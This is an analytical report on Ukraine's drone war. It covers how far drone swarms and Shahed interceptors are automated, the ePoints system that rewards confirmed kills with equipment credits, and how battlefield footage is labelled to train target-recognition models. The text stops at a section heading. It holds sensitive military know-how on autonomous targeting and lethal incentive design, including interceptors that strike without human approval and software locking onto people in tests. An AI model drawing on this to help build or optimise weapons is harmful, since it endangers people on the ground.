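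A large number of drones is therefore not enough. Robert Tollast's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (RUSI, 2026) mentions that researchers controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015. Drones in light shows fly in much larger formations, but they follow a pre-written programme.

| System | What people do | What the machines coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi assault | Steer the machines | Nothing |
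| AI KIT | Assign the mission and route | Nothing reported |
| Lasar's Group bombers | Line up each strike | Nothing reported |
| Pasika | Choose targets and control or hand over each attack | Spacing between drones |
| Swarmer's team of three | Mark targets and order strikes | Timing of the bombers' attacks |

Swarmer comes closest to meeting Kupriienko's definition, but its usual team doesn't fully meet it. The team has a single point of failure, because the operator marks targets in the video from one reconnaissance drone. If the Russians shoot that drone down, the bombers can presumably finish the current attack but have no source of new targets. A group of ten FPV drones that could all search for targets and take over one another's tasks might qualify.

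Tollast writes that Ukraine has not used swarms on any meaningful scale, and he prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for current technology. Kupriienko, who has a commercial interest in saying otherwise, agreed in spring 2026 that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread. In August, Chulyk was still estimating what a swarming attack drone would cost. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls coordinated swarms a "battlefield staple" in Ukraine, which is true only if three drones that time their attacks together count as a swarm.

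Tollast argues that armies shouldn't wait for true swarms, because one person controlling several simpler machines already brings large gains. Those gains shrink if one person has to approve every target. Twenty drones that arrive together may find twenty targets, and then the operator's attention, rather than flying time, becomes the bottleneck.

Kupriienko proposes that a person approve an area and a type of target instead. He gives the example of ten drones sent to find and strike tanks or jammers inside a "kill box", an area that a commander has opened to attack. The commander must make sure there are no civilians there, as they would before firing a salvo of Grad rockets. Kupriienko says the drones would not decide what to do, because people would have set their priorities.

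The comparison with rockets is a good argument that the commander remains responsible, but a weaker one that the commander has chosen the targets. A rocket crew knows roughly where and when its salvo will land, while the drones would search the area and could mistake a tractor for a tank, or find a car that drove in after the order. The drones might still do less harm than rockets that hit everything in the area. But a drone that finds a tank and attacks it without human approval is a fully autonomous weapon, even if a person chose the area. Kupriienko also said that, with a swarm, an operator can no longer intervene when something goes wrong. Swarmer's crews could still abort a mission in 2025, when they were usually flying three drones.

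## Interceptor drones against Shaheds

Having a person approve every target is more of a bottleneck in air defence, because Russia decides how many targets arrive and when. Most of them are Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities and now often builds itself under the name Geran. *Ukraine's interceptor drones set record* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Russia sent 999 drones on 24 March 2026 and that Ukraine destroyed more than 94 per cent of them. In *Inside Ukraine's Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds* (Altman, 2026), Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, said just after an attack in May that more than 1,300 Shaheds had come within 24 hours. He said that air defence had hit 97 per cent of them, which would mean that about 40 were not hit.

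### Why air defence suits automation

Missiles are too expensive to use against Shaheds. A Patriot missile costs about $5 million and a Shahed about $100,000, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*. Eric Schmidt says in Gardels's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that Russia aims to build 1,000 Shaheds a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot missiles in a year. Ukraine therefore turned to interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. Some cost about $1,000.

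The Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall told The New York Times that it could make 50,000 interceptors a month, but that training enough skilled pilots was a bigger challenge (Varenikova, 2026). Each pilot flies one mission at a time, and crews stay on duty around the clock.

They also have very little time. The newest jet-powered Gerans reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that the faster models can cut the reaction time of soldiers who hunt drones with machine guns from about a minute to six seconds. An interceptor pilot may have even less time. Dmytro, a soldier interviewed for LB.ua's *Drone itself is just ammunition* (2026), said that with his crew's previous drone he had to start looking for the target on the screen from about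 200 metres away. A drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 1.4 seconds. At night the pilot has only a thermal image to search.

Some Shaheds now swerve to avoid interceptors. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that software could react to a swerve or a gust of wind better than a pilot working through a delayed video link. The task that remains after someone decides to destroy a Shahed is mostly flying the interceptor, and she called it "just execution".

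A Shahed also carries no people, so automating attacks on it is easier to justify than automating attacks on soldiers. Software that targets soldiers may kill a civilian by mistake, while hesitating to shoot down a Shahed may kill people on the ground. A Shahed is easier to recognize too, because it has a distinctive triangular shape and is usually seen against the sky. Bondar said that software could not yet reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The case for automation still depends on the software being right that the object is a Shahed, or at least that nobody is inside it.

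### One interception

Detection begins with radars and microphones. Some of Ukraine's ground radars have a range of up to 100 kilometres and others only 10 to 35, UNITED24 Media reports, and together they do not cover the whole country. Luka, a pilot in Dmytro's crew, told LB.ua that programs predicting a drone's path could be wrong by a kilometre. He trusted the radar more if it was properly calibrated and a competent operator was watching it.

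In 2025, a crew of three or four people usually did the rest: a pilot, a navigator, a technician who fitted the explosive and sometimes an engineer for the catapult or antennas. *How Ukraine's air defence warriors take aim at Putin's drone swarms*, an August 2025 article in The Times of London, describes a pilot steering an interceptor at high speed with a games-console controller. The pilot locked on to the Shahed, and the thermal camera showed its engine in growing detail until the interceptor struck.

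Varenikova watched SkyFall test a more automated interceptor, the P1-Sun Long, in a forest in June 2026. The crew launched a lightweight replica of a Shahed, and the pilot sent the interceptor after it. The software detected the replica long before the pilot could have and marked it on the screen with a green square. The pilot flew the interceptor closer until the shape was clear, set the software to follow the replica and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, the pilot pressed a button to approve the final attack.

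MaXon, a Ukrainian start-up, has automated more of the sequence. Its system takes target positions from the country's radar network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. The operator picks a target and clicks once. The interceptor then flies to the target's position, finds the Shahed with its camera, and rams it or blows it up. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Next-generation interceptors* that the system has succeeded in combat in the Kharkiv region.

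| Step | Piloted interceptor, 2025 | SkyFall, 2026 | MaXon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radars and other sensors | Radars and other sensors | National radar network |
| Choosing the target | Crew | Crew | Operator |
| Launch | Crew | Crew | On the operator's command |
| Approach | Pilot | Pilot, then software | Software |
| Recognition on camera | Pilot | Software, then pilot | Software |
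| Approving the attack | Pilot | Pilot, just before impact | Operator, at the start |
| Final approach | Pilot, sometimes with target lock | Software | Software |

The ministry says MaXon automates 95 per cent of the interception but does not explain what it counted. The timing of the human approval is more informative. SkyFall's pilot approves an object visible on the screen, whereas MaXon's operator approves a radar track and the software later decides whether the object in front of its camera is the one the operator meant. An interceptor flying at 350 kilometres an hour takes nearly seven minutes to cover 40 kilometres, long enough for another aircraft to enter the area.

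Both systems keep a human in the loop, but Hrytseniuk told Altman that Ukrainian crews mostly worked "on the loop", the role Schmidt expects people to have, and that interceptors brought down many more Shaheds when they did not need the crew's permission. He may have meant only that crews do not approve the strike a second time just before impact. But he also described winged interceptors that patrol for hours near the Black Sea and destroy any Shahed they find. If nobody approves each target, these interceptors are fully autonomous weapons.

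### Merops and the 95 per cent

Merops, the interceptor system from Schmidt's venture, had this kind of software before most Ukrainian designs did. It consists of a radar, a launcher, a ground station and a winged interceptor called Surveyor, which costs about $15,000. The crew operates the system with Xbox controllers. InternetUA, citing Business Insider, reports that the interceptor flies at more than 280 kilometres an hour and destroys its target by hitting it or exploding beside it.

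Altman says the United States sent it to Ukraine in 2024, but Oleksandr, who runs an anti-Shahed project at the Ukrainian charity Dignitas, told LB.ua that it began operating in May 2025. Trials may have taken place in between.

On 3 July 2025, Schmidt and Rustem Umerov, then Ukraine's defence minister, signed a memorandum in Denmark with President Zelenskyy present. According to President of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Swift Beat Sign Memorandum to Expand Production of Unmanned Systems* (2025), Schmidt's company Swift Beat would give Ukraine priority and sell it drones at cost, with hundreds of thousands promised that year and more in 2026. That total included quadcopters and other drones as well as interceptors, although Zelenskyy emphasised interceptors.

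Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister and now defence minister, said Merops had a hit rate as high as 95 per cent. Chivers reports that Fedorov showed videos of Merops striking Shaheds at high speed. Videos of hits cannot establish a hit rate because they leave out the misses. Chivers does not give the number of launches, the period covered or the definition of a hit.

The definition could make a large difference. If a crew sends a second interceptor whenever the first one misses, and each has a 78 per cent chance of hitting, the crew will destroy about 95 per cent of its targets, because both will miss only about 5 per cent of the time (0.22 × 0.22). The figure may also leave out interceptors that never found a Shahed.

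The best published count comes from Oleksandr. In the most successful Merops shift of 2026, one crew destroyed 32 targets with 34 interceptors, or 94 per cent. A rate of about 95 per cent is therefore possible on a very good night, but a record is weak evidence of the rate on an average one. Oleksandr's record for any type of interceptor was 47 targets with 54 drones, or 87 per cent.

Merops would make financial sense at a much lower hit rate. Even if only 15 per cent of its interceptors hit, destroying a Shahed would take $100,000 worth of interceptors, about the price of the Shahed. The hit rate matters much more to the people endangered by the drones that get through. Merops would not make financial sense against the Molniya, a small Russian attack drone that costs up to $1,600, even if every interceptor hit.

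Soldiers who have used Merops are enthusiastic. Dmytro said it highlighted targets and locked on to them from far enough away to make the job 50 per cent easier. Luka compared the crew's previous interceptors to Zhigulis, a basic Soviet car, and Merops to a Ferrari. They were still training on it, but they had flown its Ukrainian rivals in combat. FPRI (2026), an American research institute, also ranks Merops among Ukraine's most effective defences against Shaheds.

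Its engineers needed only two weeks to find an answer when Shaheds began dodging interceptors in July and August 2025, Oleksandr said. But new software helps only if crews install it, and an instructor knew of soldiers who did not update their ground station and could not explain why. *US Downs Shahed with Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor* (Dubovyk, 2026) reports that American troops in Kuwait shot down an Iranian Shahed with Merops in July 2026, their first combat success with the system. Several NATO countries have also adopted it.

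### Piloted interceptors still do most of the work

In July 2025 Militarnyi's *9 out of 10 Shaheds Shot Down in Ukraine Attributed to Interceptors* relayed a report crediting Schmidt's interceptors with about 90 per cent of the Shaheds that drones had brought down. This was a share of a small total, not a hit rate. Ukraine began to deploy its own piloted interceptors widely only that August. In September they accounted for 9 of the 16 Shaheds shot down in the 7th Air Assault Corps' area, according to the corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps' Area of Responsibility* (2025).

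UNITED24 Media reported that Merops had destroyed more than 1,000 Shaheds by November 2025. In February 2026 alone, interceptors of all kinds destroyed more than 10,000 Russian fixed-wing drones, according to the defence ministry. Unless Merops had expanded extremely quickly, cheaper Ukrainian interceptors must have destroyed most of these. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law, whose sister company was testing its own interceptor, had said in autumn 2025 that most of those interceptors lacked Merops's AI.

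AI still played a small part, judging by SkyFall's figures. Between November 2025 and June 2026, its interceptors made thousands of hits, of which dozens were AI-assisted. If that means fewer than 100 out of at least 2,000, AI assisted fewer than one in twenty. For MaXon, the ministry reported a successful combat test but gave no total.

Official totals are hard to compare. UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* reports Commander-in-Chief Oleksandr Syrskyi's count of more than 3,500 drones destroyed by interceptors in May 2026, barely a third of the February figure. Yet in Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*, Fedorov says that interceptors' share of downed Shaheds had doubled and that Russia was launching more Shaheds. The most likely explanation is that the February figure included many reconnaissance drones and Syrskyi's did not, but neither official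 specified which drones were counted.

Good pilots can apparently do very well without much automation. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate* takes the 95% figure from an interview with a pilot, call sign Hulk, who had downed two Shaheds from 500 kilometres away. Another pilot, Luka, called any shootdown "a huge stroke of luck". Automation probably helps a pilot like Luka more than one like Hulk, as it did with the Bumblebee.

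Ukrainian makers are quickly adding automation to their interceptor drones. The pilot of a LITAVR interceptor locks on to the target and then controls only the drone's speed, according to UNITED24 Media. Another interceptor, the Dancer, takes off by itself, flies to the area that radar indicates and looks for targets, according to its maker. The company told RBC-Ukraine that one operator could control several at once.

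Software cannot make up for a slow interceptor. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's answer to Russia's jet-powered Shaheds* that jet-powered drones get past Ukraine's defences far more often than propeller-driven ones. Luka implied that his crew could not catch one at full speed. But jet drones slow down to manoeuvre, and ordinary interceptors sometimes bring them down when they do.

### ALITA

Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who is also the main witness to a disputed test of autonomous attack drones, is building a battery of 64 interceptors called ALITA. Small Wars Journal describes it as autonomous up to the last step, where a person must approve the attack. Even if every interceptor hit a drone, it would take 16 such batteries to stop the 999 drones of 24 March.

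Like SkyFall's button, approval at the last step lets a person look at what the interceptor has found. But one operator taking five seconds over each of 64 targets would need more than five minutes to approve them all. The approval must also reach the interceptor when it is close to the Shahed, and Russia has begun fitting Shaheds with jammers. ALITA's designers will have to decide whether an interceptor that loses its link should let the Shahed go or attack without permission.

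Ukrainian rules may not require the approval. According to Small Wars Journal, they prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a narrower ban, which covers only such targeting of humans. This fits better with Hrytseniuk's account of interceptors that do not wait for permission. If the ban is that narrow, Kokhanovskyy could remove the last approval without breaking it, as long as ALITA attacked only uncrewed drones.

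### What can go wrong when the target is a machine

An interceptor may attack a Ukrainian long-range drone, or another interceptor chasing a target in the same area. Units already have trouble keeping track of friendly drones, as Jajcay's team found when Ukrainian jammers brought down some of its drones. Radar should help, since an object first tracked over Russia is unlikely to be Ukrainian, but only if the interceptor finds that same object.

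Mistaking a crewed aircraft for a drone would be much worse. Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022, which removes most of the aircraft that could be hit by mistake, but its fighter jets also hunt Russian drones. Countries that buy interceptors to protect busy airports will not have that safety margin. Some interceptors can also be used to attack crewed aircraft deliberately. Ukraine's Alexa Spatium, built mainly to stop jet-powered drones, can target helicopters as well, Army Technology reports. The argument that an interceptor's target has no one aboard does not apply to that use.

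A successful interception can still hurt people, because wreckage, and sometimes a live warhead, falls to the ground. The best protection is to intercept early. A senior instructor at Dignitas told LB.ua that when up to 30 Shaheds head for Kyiv from the Chernihiv region, crews now destroy them on the way. Crews cannot always choose where a drone comes down. A volunteer named Oksana tried five times to intercept a jet-powered Shahed that was circling because of jamming, and it eventually crashed on its own.

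An interceptor that finds no target still carries an explosive charge. LITAVR's pilot can switch the detonator to a safe mode and fly the drone home, according to *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h* from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Merops destroys itself instead. Its makers added the self-destruct function to keep the technology from the Russians, but it could also prevent a live charge from reaching the ground if the drone destroys itself high enough up.

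Bad weather makes the cameras unreliable, and Oleksandr considered it the biggest problem for interceptors. Denys, an instructor, had flown in hail, heavy snow and fog, but with older drones guided by hand. Crews that rely on automatic recognition therefore still need people who can fly without it.

It is also easier to adapt the software from targeting machines to targeting people than to extend the justification for using it. During the forest tests that Varenikova attended, SkyFall's staff walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers. A drone's targeting system found one of them, locked on and waited for the pilot's order to strike or stand down.

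## Points for confirmed hits and the market they are spent in

Most of the hit rates quoted so far come from companies or officials with a weapon to promote. The Ukrainian government has a far larger record of what drones hit, because it has rewarded units for sending in evidence since 2024. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, units earn ePoints for successful attacks they can show on video. They spend the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1 Market, an online store that Brave1 runs. Commanders can therefore choose weapons that procurement officials used to choose for them, and units with more confirmed hits can buy more.

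### From a video to a delivery

The points programme asks for at least two videos of each hit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, describes two videos of a hit in April 2026 by the Spartan Brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard. In the first, an attack drone dives at a Russian soldier in a field, and the picture cuts out as the drone reaches him. In the second, filmed by a surveillance drone, he lies motionless.

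Units report their hits through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's shared digital map and reporting system. Analysts in Kyiv then watch the footage. When the BBC visited them for *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* in July 2025, they were checking thousands of hits a day and sorting targets into "hit" and "destroyed", which earn different numbers of points. Artillery was the hardest to judge because the Russians hide their guns and dig them in. The analysts also check time stamps, according to Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* (2025), which summarizes a New York Times report.

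In summer 2025 Fedorov announced that Brave1 would take over verifying hits and assigning points, UNITED24 Media reported. Brave1 also funds weapons developers and runs the store where points are spent. Outsiders can check little of this, and The Washington Post could not verify the Spartan Brigade's videos.

The soldier in the field appeared to be an infantryman, so killing him would earn 12 points. In September 2025 one point bought about 10,000 hryvnias ($242) worth of equipment, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). At that rate, 12 points would buy six Vyriy FPV drones with the TFL-1 guidance module, at 18,500 hryvnias each.

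To order from Brave1 Market, a unit logs in through DELTA and chooses a product, according to dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*. The order goes straight to the manufacturer. The state pays and arranges delivery through DOT-Chain Defence, the Defence Procurement Agency's online ordering system. Before this arrangement began in August 2025, units converted their points into cash and bought products themselves.

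The 3rd Assault Brigade was the first to receive drones under the new system, six days after ordering them, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Delivery then took ten days on average. A year later the average was seven days for items in stock, but goods not yet made take about a month and a half across DOT-Chain Defence as a whole. In August 2026 Brave1 also began letting units order drones built to their own specifications, TechRadar's *Ukraine just launched a shocking system letting soldiers custom-order strike drones* reports.

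The points belong to the unit. Soldiers can also receive cash for destroyed equipment under a separate scheme that depends on their commanders, as drone battalion commander Maksym Bohachuk explains in ArmyInform's *There are rewards in E-Points and monetary ones* (2026).

### A billion dollars in a year

By late August 2025, units had ordered 22,000 items for just over 1 billion hryvnias, according to *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. UNN's *Amazon for war* put the total late that year at 148,000 items and 8.5 billion hryvnias. The defence ministry's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* reported in April 2026 that units had ordered another 14 billion hryvnias' worth since January and had already received 181,000 items. By June the total was more than 500,000 drones and 33 billion hryvnias,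 for over 400 units, according to the ministry's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

The latest total for points alone is from August 2026, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Troops have placed $1 billion in orders* that units had ordered $1 billion of equipment in the first year and received around 500,000 items. The earlier totals average about 45,000 hryvnias per item in August 2025, 57,000 in late 2025 and 66,000 in June 2026, so units have probably been buying more bombers, ground robots and other large machines along with their FPV drones.

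In November 2026, h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) reported a larger figure, with more than 1.5 million items worth over 100 billion hryvnias delivered since July 2025. Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine's unique 1,800-item weapons store?*, puts the orders at over $2 billion. These totals cover all of DOT-Chain Defence, where units also spend ordinary budget money, according to the ministry's *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026). They presumably include orders paid for with points, but they don't measure how many points units have spent.

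The state budget funds what units buy with their points. In September 2025 the government moved just over 2 billion hryvnias of unspent military tax into the programme, according to the ministry's *Government allocates over UAH 2 billion to Ministry of Defence*. By the following spring, units were ordering about 5 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment a month, Hrytseniuk says in RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів* ("Drones sold on Brave1 Market in a year"). At that rate, the September allocation would have lasted about 12 days.

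### Changing what a hit is worth

Officials keep the full list of values secret but have published some. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving "ePoints" systems for decentralised procurement* gives the most recent. A dash in the table means no value was given.

| Target | July 2025 (BBC) | November 2025 (Firstpost) | Summer 2026 (Petrov) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Soldier wounded | – | 8 | 12 |
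| Soldier captured | 60 | 120 | – |
| Tank damaged or immobilised | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | up to 70 | – |

Killing a soldier at first earned two points. Officials raised this to six in October 2024 and later to 12. Firstpost dates the second increase to May 2025, but in July Brave1 was still telling the BBC that the value was six. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, a government account, dates it to September, which is more likely. Some of the confusion may come from the Times report, reprinted as The Star's *Points for the kill* (2025), which values a strike on two soldiers on a motorcycle on 19 July at up to 24 points, consistent with the later rate of 12 per soldier.

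The increases came after Russia changed tactics, pulling its vehicles back from the front and sending soldiers forward in ones, twos and threes, on foot or on motorcycles. A pilot with the call sign Red told the Times that vehicles had become extremely rare and that any that appeared had a line of drones waiting for it. In July 2025 a destroyed tank was worth as many points as nearly seven dead soldiers. After the points for a dead soldier doubled, it was worth as many as just over three. By spring 2026 a Russian drone pilot was worth twice as many points as an infantryman.

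Officials have also expanded the points system. They added supply runs by ground robots in September 2025, according to dev.ua's *The government has expanded the "Drone Army.Bonus" program*. In March 2026 they added snipers, army aviation and the mobile groups that shoot at Shaheds, according to the ministry's *Updated e-Points system*. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

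### Whether AI guidance earns a bonus

The Fourth Law said in September 2025 that each confirmed strike with its TFL-1 module would earn additional points. Ukrainska Pravda and Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* both reported this, but neither quotes an official or gives the size of the bonus. The ministry's March 2026 update introduced a multiplier for "innovative use" of unmanned systems, which could cover AI guidance, though the ministry did not mention it. Officials' published point values depend on the target and the damage, so for now the AI bonus is only the manufacturer's claim.

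Units have a good reason to buy the modules even without a bonus. At 10,000 hryvnias a point, killing a soldier earns a unit equipment worth about $2,900, while TFL-1 costs about $70. The module pays for itself if it turns one more sortie in 41 into a kill. That is a much smaller improvement than the rise of about a fifth needed when counting only the cost per hit. DroneXL reports that units can spend points on the Kolibri 10 Advance, a drone with TFL-1 built in. ArmyInform counted 46 AI products on Brave1 Market in August 2026.

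If guided drones work better, they should sell better. According to the ministry's *Troops order the largest volume of UAVs, UGVs and EW systems*, manufacturers can see how their products rank, how many missions they have flown and which units use them most. The ministry also uses the results to decide what to buy centrally.

A ranking based on combat results can still favour the wrong drone. Units choose their own equipment, so if the best crews prefer guided drones, the guidance will get credit for the crews' skill. Counting hits also favours the drones that crews launch most often. Dividing hits by missions would correct for that if units record their failures as carefully as the attacks that earn them points.

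### How points concentrate equipment

Suppose two units each start with 100 of the guided Vyriy drones and attack only infantry. Unit A kills a soldier with 20 of every 100 drones, and unit B with 10. At 12 points a kill and 10,000 hryvnias a point, A earns enough for about 130 new drones and B enough for 65. If both keep spending all their points on the same drone, the gap between their stocks grows quickly.

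| | Unit A's drones | Unit B's drones |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After one round | 130 | 65 |
| After two rounds | 168 | 42 |
| After three rounds | 218 | 27 |

Unit A is twice as good and ends up with eight times as many drones. A unit's stock grows if it gets more than about 15 kills per 100 drones and shrinks if it gets fewer.

A point may buy less now than it did in 2025. Petrov reports that units earned 914,101 points in May 2026. Those points would be worth 9.1 billion hryvnias at the old rate, but units were ordering only about 5 billion hryvnias' worth of goods a month. Either they were saving points, or a point was worth only about 5,500 hryvnias. At that value, a unit would need about 28 kills per 100 drones to break even, and A's stock would shrink too.

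The real distribution in May was very uneven. The Security Service's Special Operations Centre "A", known as Alpha, earned 101,074 points, and the 414th Brigade, known as Madyar's Birds, earned 66,718. Together they earned 18 per cent of the total. The rest of the more than 400 units in the programme averaged fewer than 1,900 points each. The same two units had led the ranking in September 2025, in the opposite order. Some of the gap must reflect size, since a brigade has many more crews than a battalion, and Petrov's figures are not adjusted for that.

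Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* summarizes the rule as giving better equipment only to units that perform. There is a good case for giving scarce drones to the crews that use them best, but a unit's score also depends on where it fights. A brigade with good pilots may still earn few points if it faces strong jammers or is in a quiet sector, and the brigade facing jammers may need better equipment more than any other.

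The ministry answers that points only buy extras on top of the central supply. The procurement figures support this, since only one in five drones the Defence Procurement Agency had bought by November 2026 reached units through DOT-Chain Defence. Hrytseniuk also told Janes that Brave1 studies what the best units do and that officials can identify weak ones that need to improve. Some infantry units without proper drone teams have created them to earn points. Even so, a struggling unit can't count on the central supply to include the particular drone it needs, and the market's main attraction is that units can choose that drone themselves.

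### Killing for points

The BBC approached more than a dozen units about the programme and got mixed answers. Volodymyr, of the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, said he and his comrades were mostly positive because the points helped replace the drones they lost. Jack, of the 22nd Mechanised Brigade, said his men were worn out and little besides the points motivated them. But a soldier with the call sign Snake said points would not stop people from deserting.

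Some soldiers found the idea itself ugly. Dymytro told the BBC that it came from a habit of turning everything into profit, "even our own damned death". Stun, a drone commander in the Achilles regiment, told the Times that it was "a brutal game", though he said his crews went where they were needed and did not chase points. Asked whether the programme was dehumanising, Fedorov replied that the inhumane thing was starting a full-scale war in the 21st century. That is a fair point about who is to blame for the war, but he didn't address how the programme may affect the soldiers who take part.

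The point values can create bad incentives. When wounding a soldier earned 8 points and killing one earned 12, a crew could gain four more points by killing a man it had already wounded. The laws of war forbid attacking a wounded soldier who has stopped fighting. Petrov's 2026 list gives 12 points for any casualty, which would remove this incentive if officials apply it to everyone seriously wounded. The large reward for prisoners also gives crews a reason to accept a surrender.

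Dymytro's more practical complaint was that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits. He also said that some deliberately attacked disabled vehicles to collect more points. Time stamps and a second video should settle many disputes over who struck first. They do less to discourage repeat attacks, because a tank is worth 20 points immobilised and 40 destroyed. Destroying an immobilised tank may also make military sense, since the Russians could tow it away and repair it. But attacking a tank that is already a wreck wastes a drone, and the analysts have to tell the two cases apart from a video.

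A programme that counts hits can also leave useful work unrewarded. Since 2025, officials have added points for reconnaissance, supply and evacuating the wounded, but they have not announced any for infantry who hold a trench all week without hitting anyone.

### Did the points raise Russian losses?

Officials credit the points with a steep rise in Russian casualties. Fedorov said in spring 2025 that raising a soldier's value from two points to six had doubled the number killed in a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*. Casualties rose again after the next increase in points. Units reported killing more than 18,000 soldiers with drones in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024. In *Today, More Than 80% of Enemy Targets Are Destroyed by Drones* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelenskyy puts the number "neutralized"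 in December at 35,000. The ministry reported 35,300 killed or seriously wounded in March 2026.

The timing fits the officials' explanation, but several other things changed too. The later totals include the seriously wounded, while the September figure may not. Russian losses usually rise in autumn and winter, when bare trees give soldiers less cover. Russia was also sending large numbers of infantry forward, and Ukraine had more drones. The programme gives units a reason to film and report hits they might once have left unrecorded, so the official count could rise faster than actual losses. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish military analysis organisation, told The Washington Post that the exact losses were difficult to confirm.

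If the higher value had drawn crews from other targets to soldiers, soldiers should make up a larger share of hits. In 2025 they accounted for nearly 240,000 of 819,737 confirmed strikes, or 29 per cent, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In March 2026, well after the doubling, their share was 23 per cent of 151,200. Hits on soldiers that month were about three-quarters higher than the monthly average for 2025, but hits of all kinds had more than doubled. This is some evidence against a large shift in what crews aim at, but it is not strong, because officials kept adding new ways to earn points.

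The programme could also increase Russian losses without motivating anyone, by sending more drones to the crews that hit most often. To separate the two effects, officials would need to change the point values for some units before others and compare the results. They can't compare members with non-members, because nearly 95 per cent of drone units have already joined.

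## Battlefield footage as training data

The DELTA system, in which units log their hits to earn points, also supplies most of the images that Ukraine's defence ministry uses to train target-recognition software. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones collect many terabytes of footage every day. Developers can do little with this footage until someone selects the useful parts and labels what they show.

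### From a video to a drone's computer

A team called Avengers began this work as volunteers in 2022 and later joined the ministry's DELTA project. According to CSIS, the team first collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads, labelled the Russian vehicles in it and used it to train models. When the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped driving past the cameras, and the footage and models lost much of their value. Drone footage showed vehicles from changing heights and angles, often as a few blurred pixels, so the team needed new examples.

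Labellers first choose which frames to label, since a video has 30 or more a second and labelling nearly identical neighbours would add little. In each chosen frame, they mark and name the objects. The ministry didn't have enough people for this, so volunteers and private companies helped. Avengers wrote common standards for them, covering details such as image resolution and season. Without such rules, two labellers may disagree on whether the same vehicle is a tank or an armoured carrier, and the software learns to confuse them. Walrus, the National Guard drone developer, told Euromaidan Press that label quality mattered far more than model quality. However, people can label only what they notice, so a gun hidden too well for anyone to spot enters the collection labelled as forest or not labelled at all.

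In training, the software repeatedly predicts what each image shows, compares its prediction with the label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. Avengers then tests the model on images that were not used in training, because a model can score well on pictures it has in effect memorised. Even using different frames from the same flight for training and testing would make the test too easy. For a particular type of Russian tank, the test images show it, for example, in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets.

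The finished model runs on a computer that is often smaller than a bar of soap, including its casing. The computer has to process the camera's images fast enough for the drone to steer by them. Each new type of drone also needs manual adjustments. The Ukrainian company ZIR System takes between several weeks and a month to fit the recognition module to a new type.

### Small models and frequent retraining

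Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small datasets. CSIS gives several reasons. A small model runs on a cheap chip, which matters on a drone that is used only once. Developers can also retrain it quickly. The Avengers team found that several specialised models analysed drone footage much more accurately than a single general-purpose model.

The small datasets are often drawn from a large one. Avengers built what it calls a universal military dataset, which developers can filter. A drone maker can ask for footage shot from the same height and with the same type of camera as its own drone. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, quotes Ruslan Prylypko of the Ukrainian technology group Aerorozvidka as saying that the maker of a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles, not pictures of tanks or trenches. Some companies don't use the ministry's data.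 ZIR trained its software on open sources, and its list of target types includes infantry and civilian cars, although the label "car" doesn't identify who is inside.

A specialised model trained on summer daylight footage may fail in snow or on a thermal camera. A company therefore needs more models, or more training examples for each, and somebody has to load the right model before the flight.

Models also go out of date. Russian crews weld cages and improvised armour onto their tanks, and CEPA notes that software trained on older pictures may no longer recognise them. Developers then have to collect and label images of the new shape, retrain the model and send the update to the front. They should also repeat the old tests, since a model retrained on caged tanks may have become worse at recognising bare ones. Developers must also find out which "tanks" in their images were inflatable decoys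 and correct the labels.

### The Brave1 Dataroom

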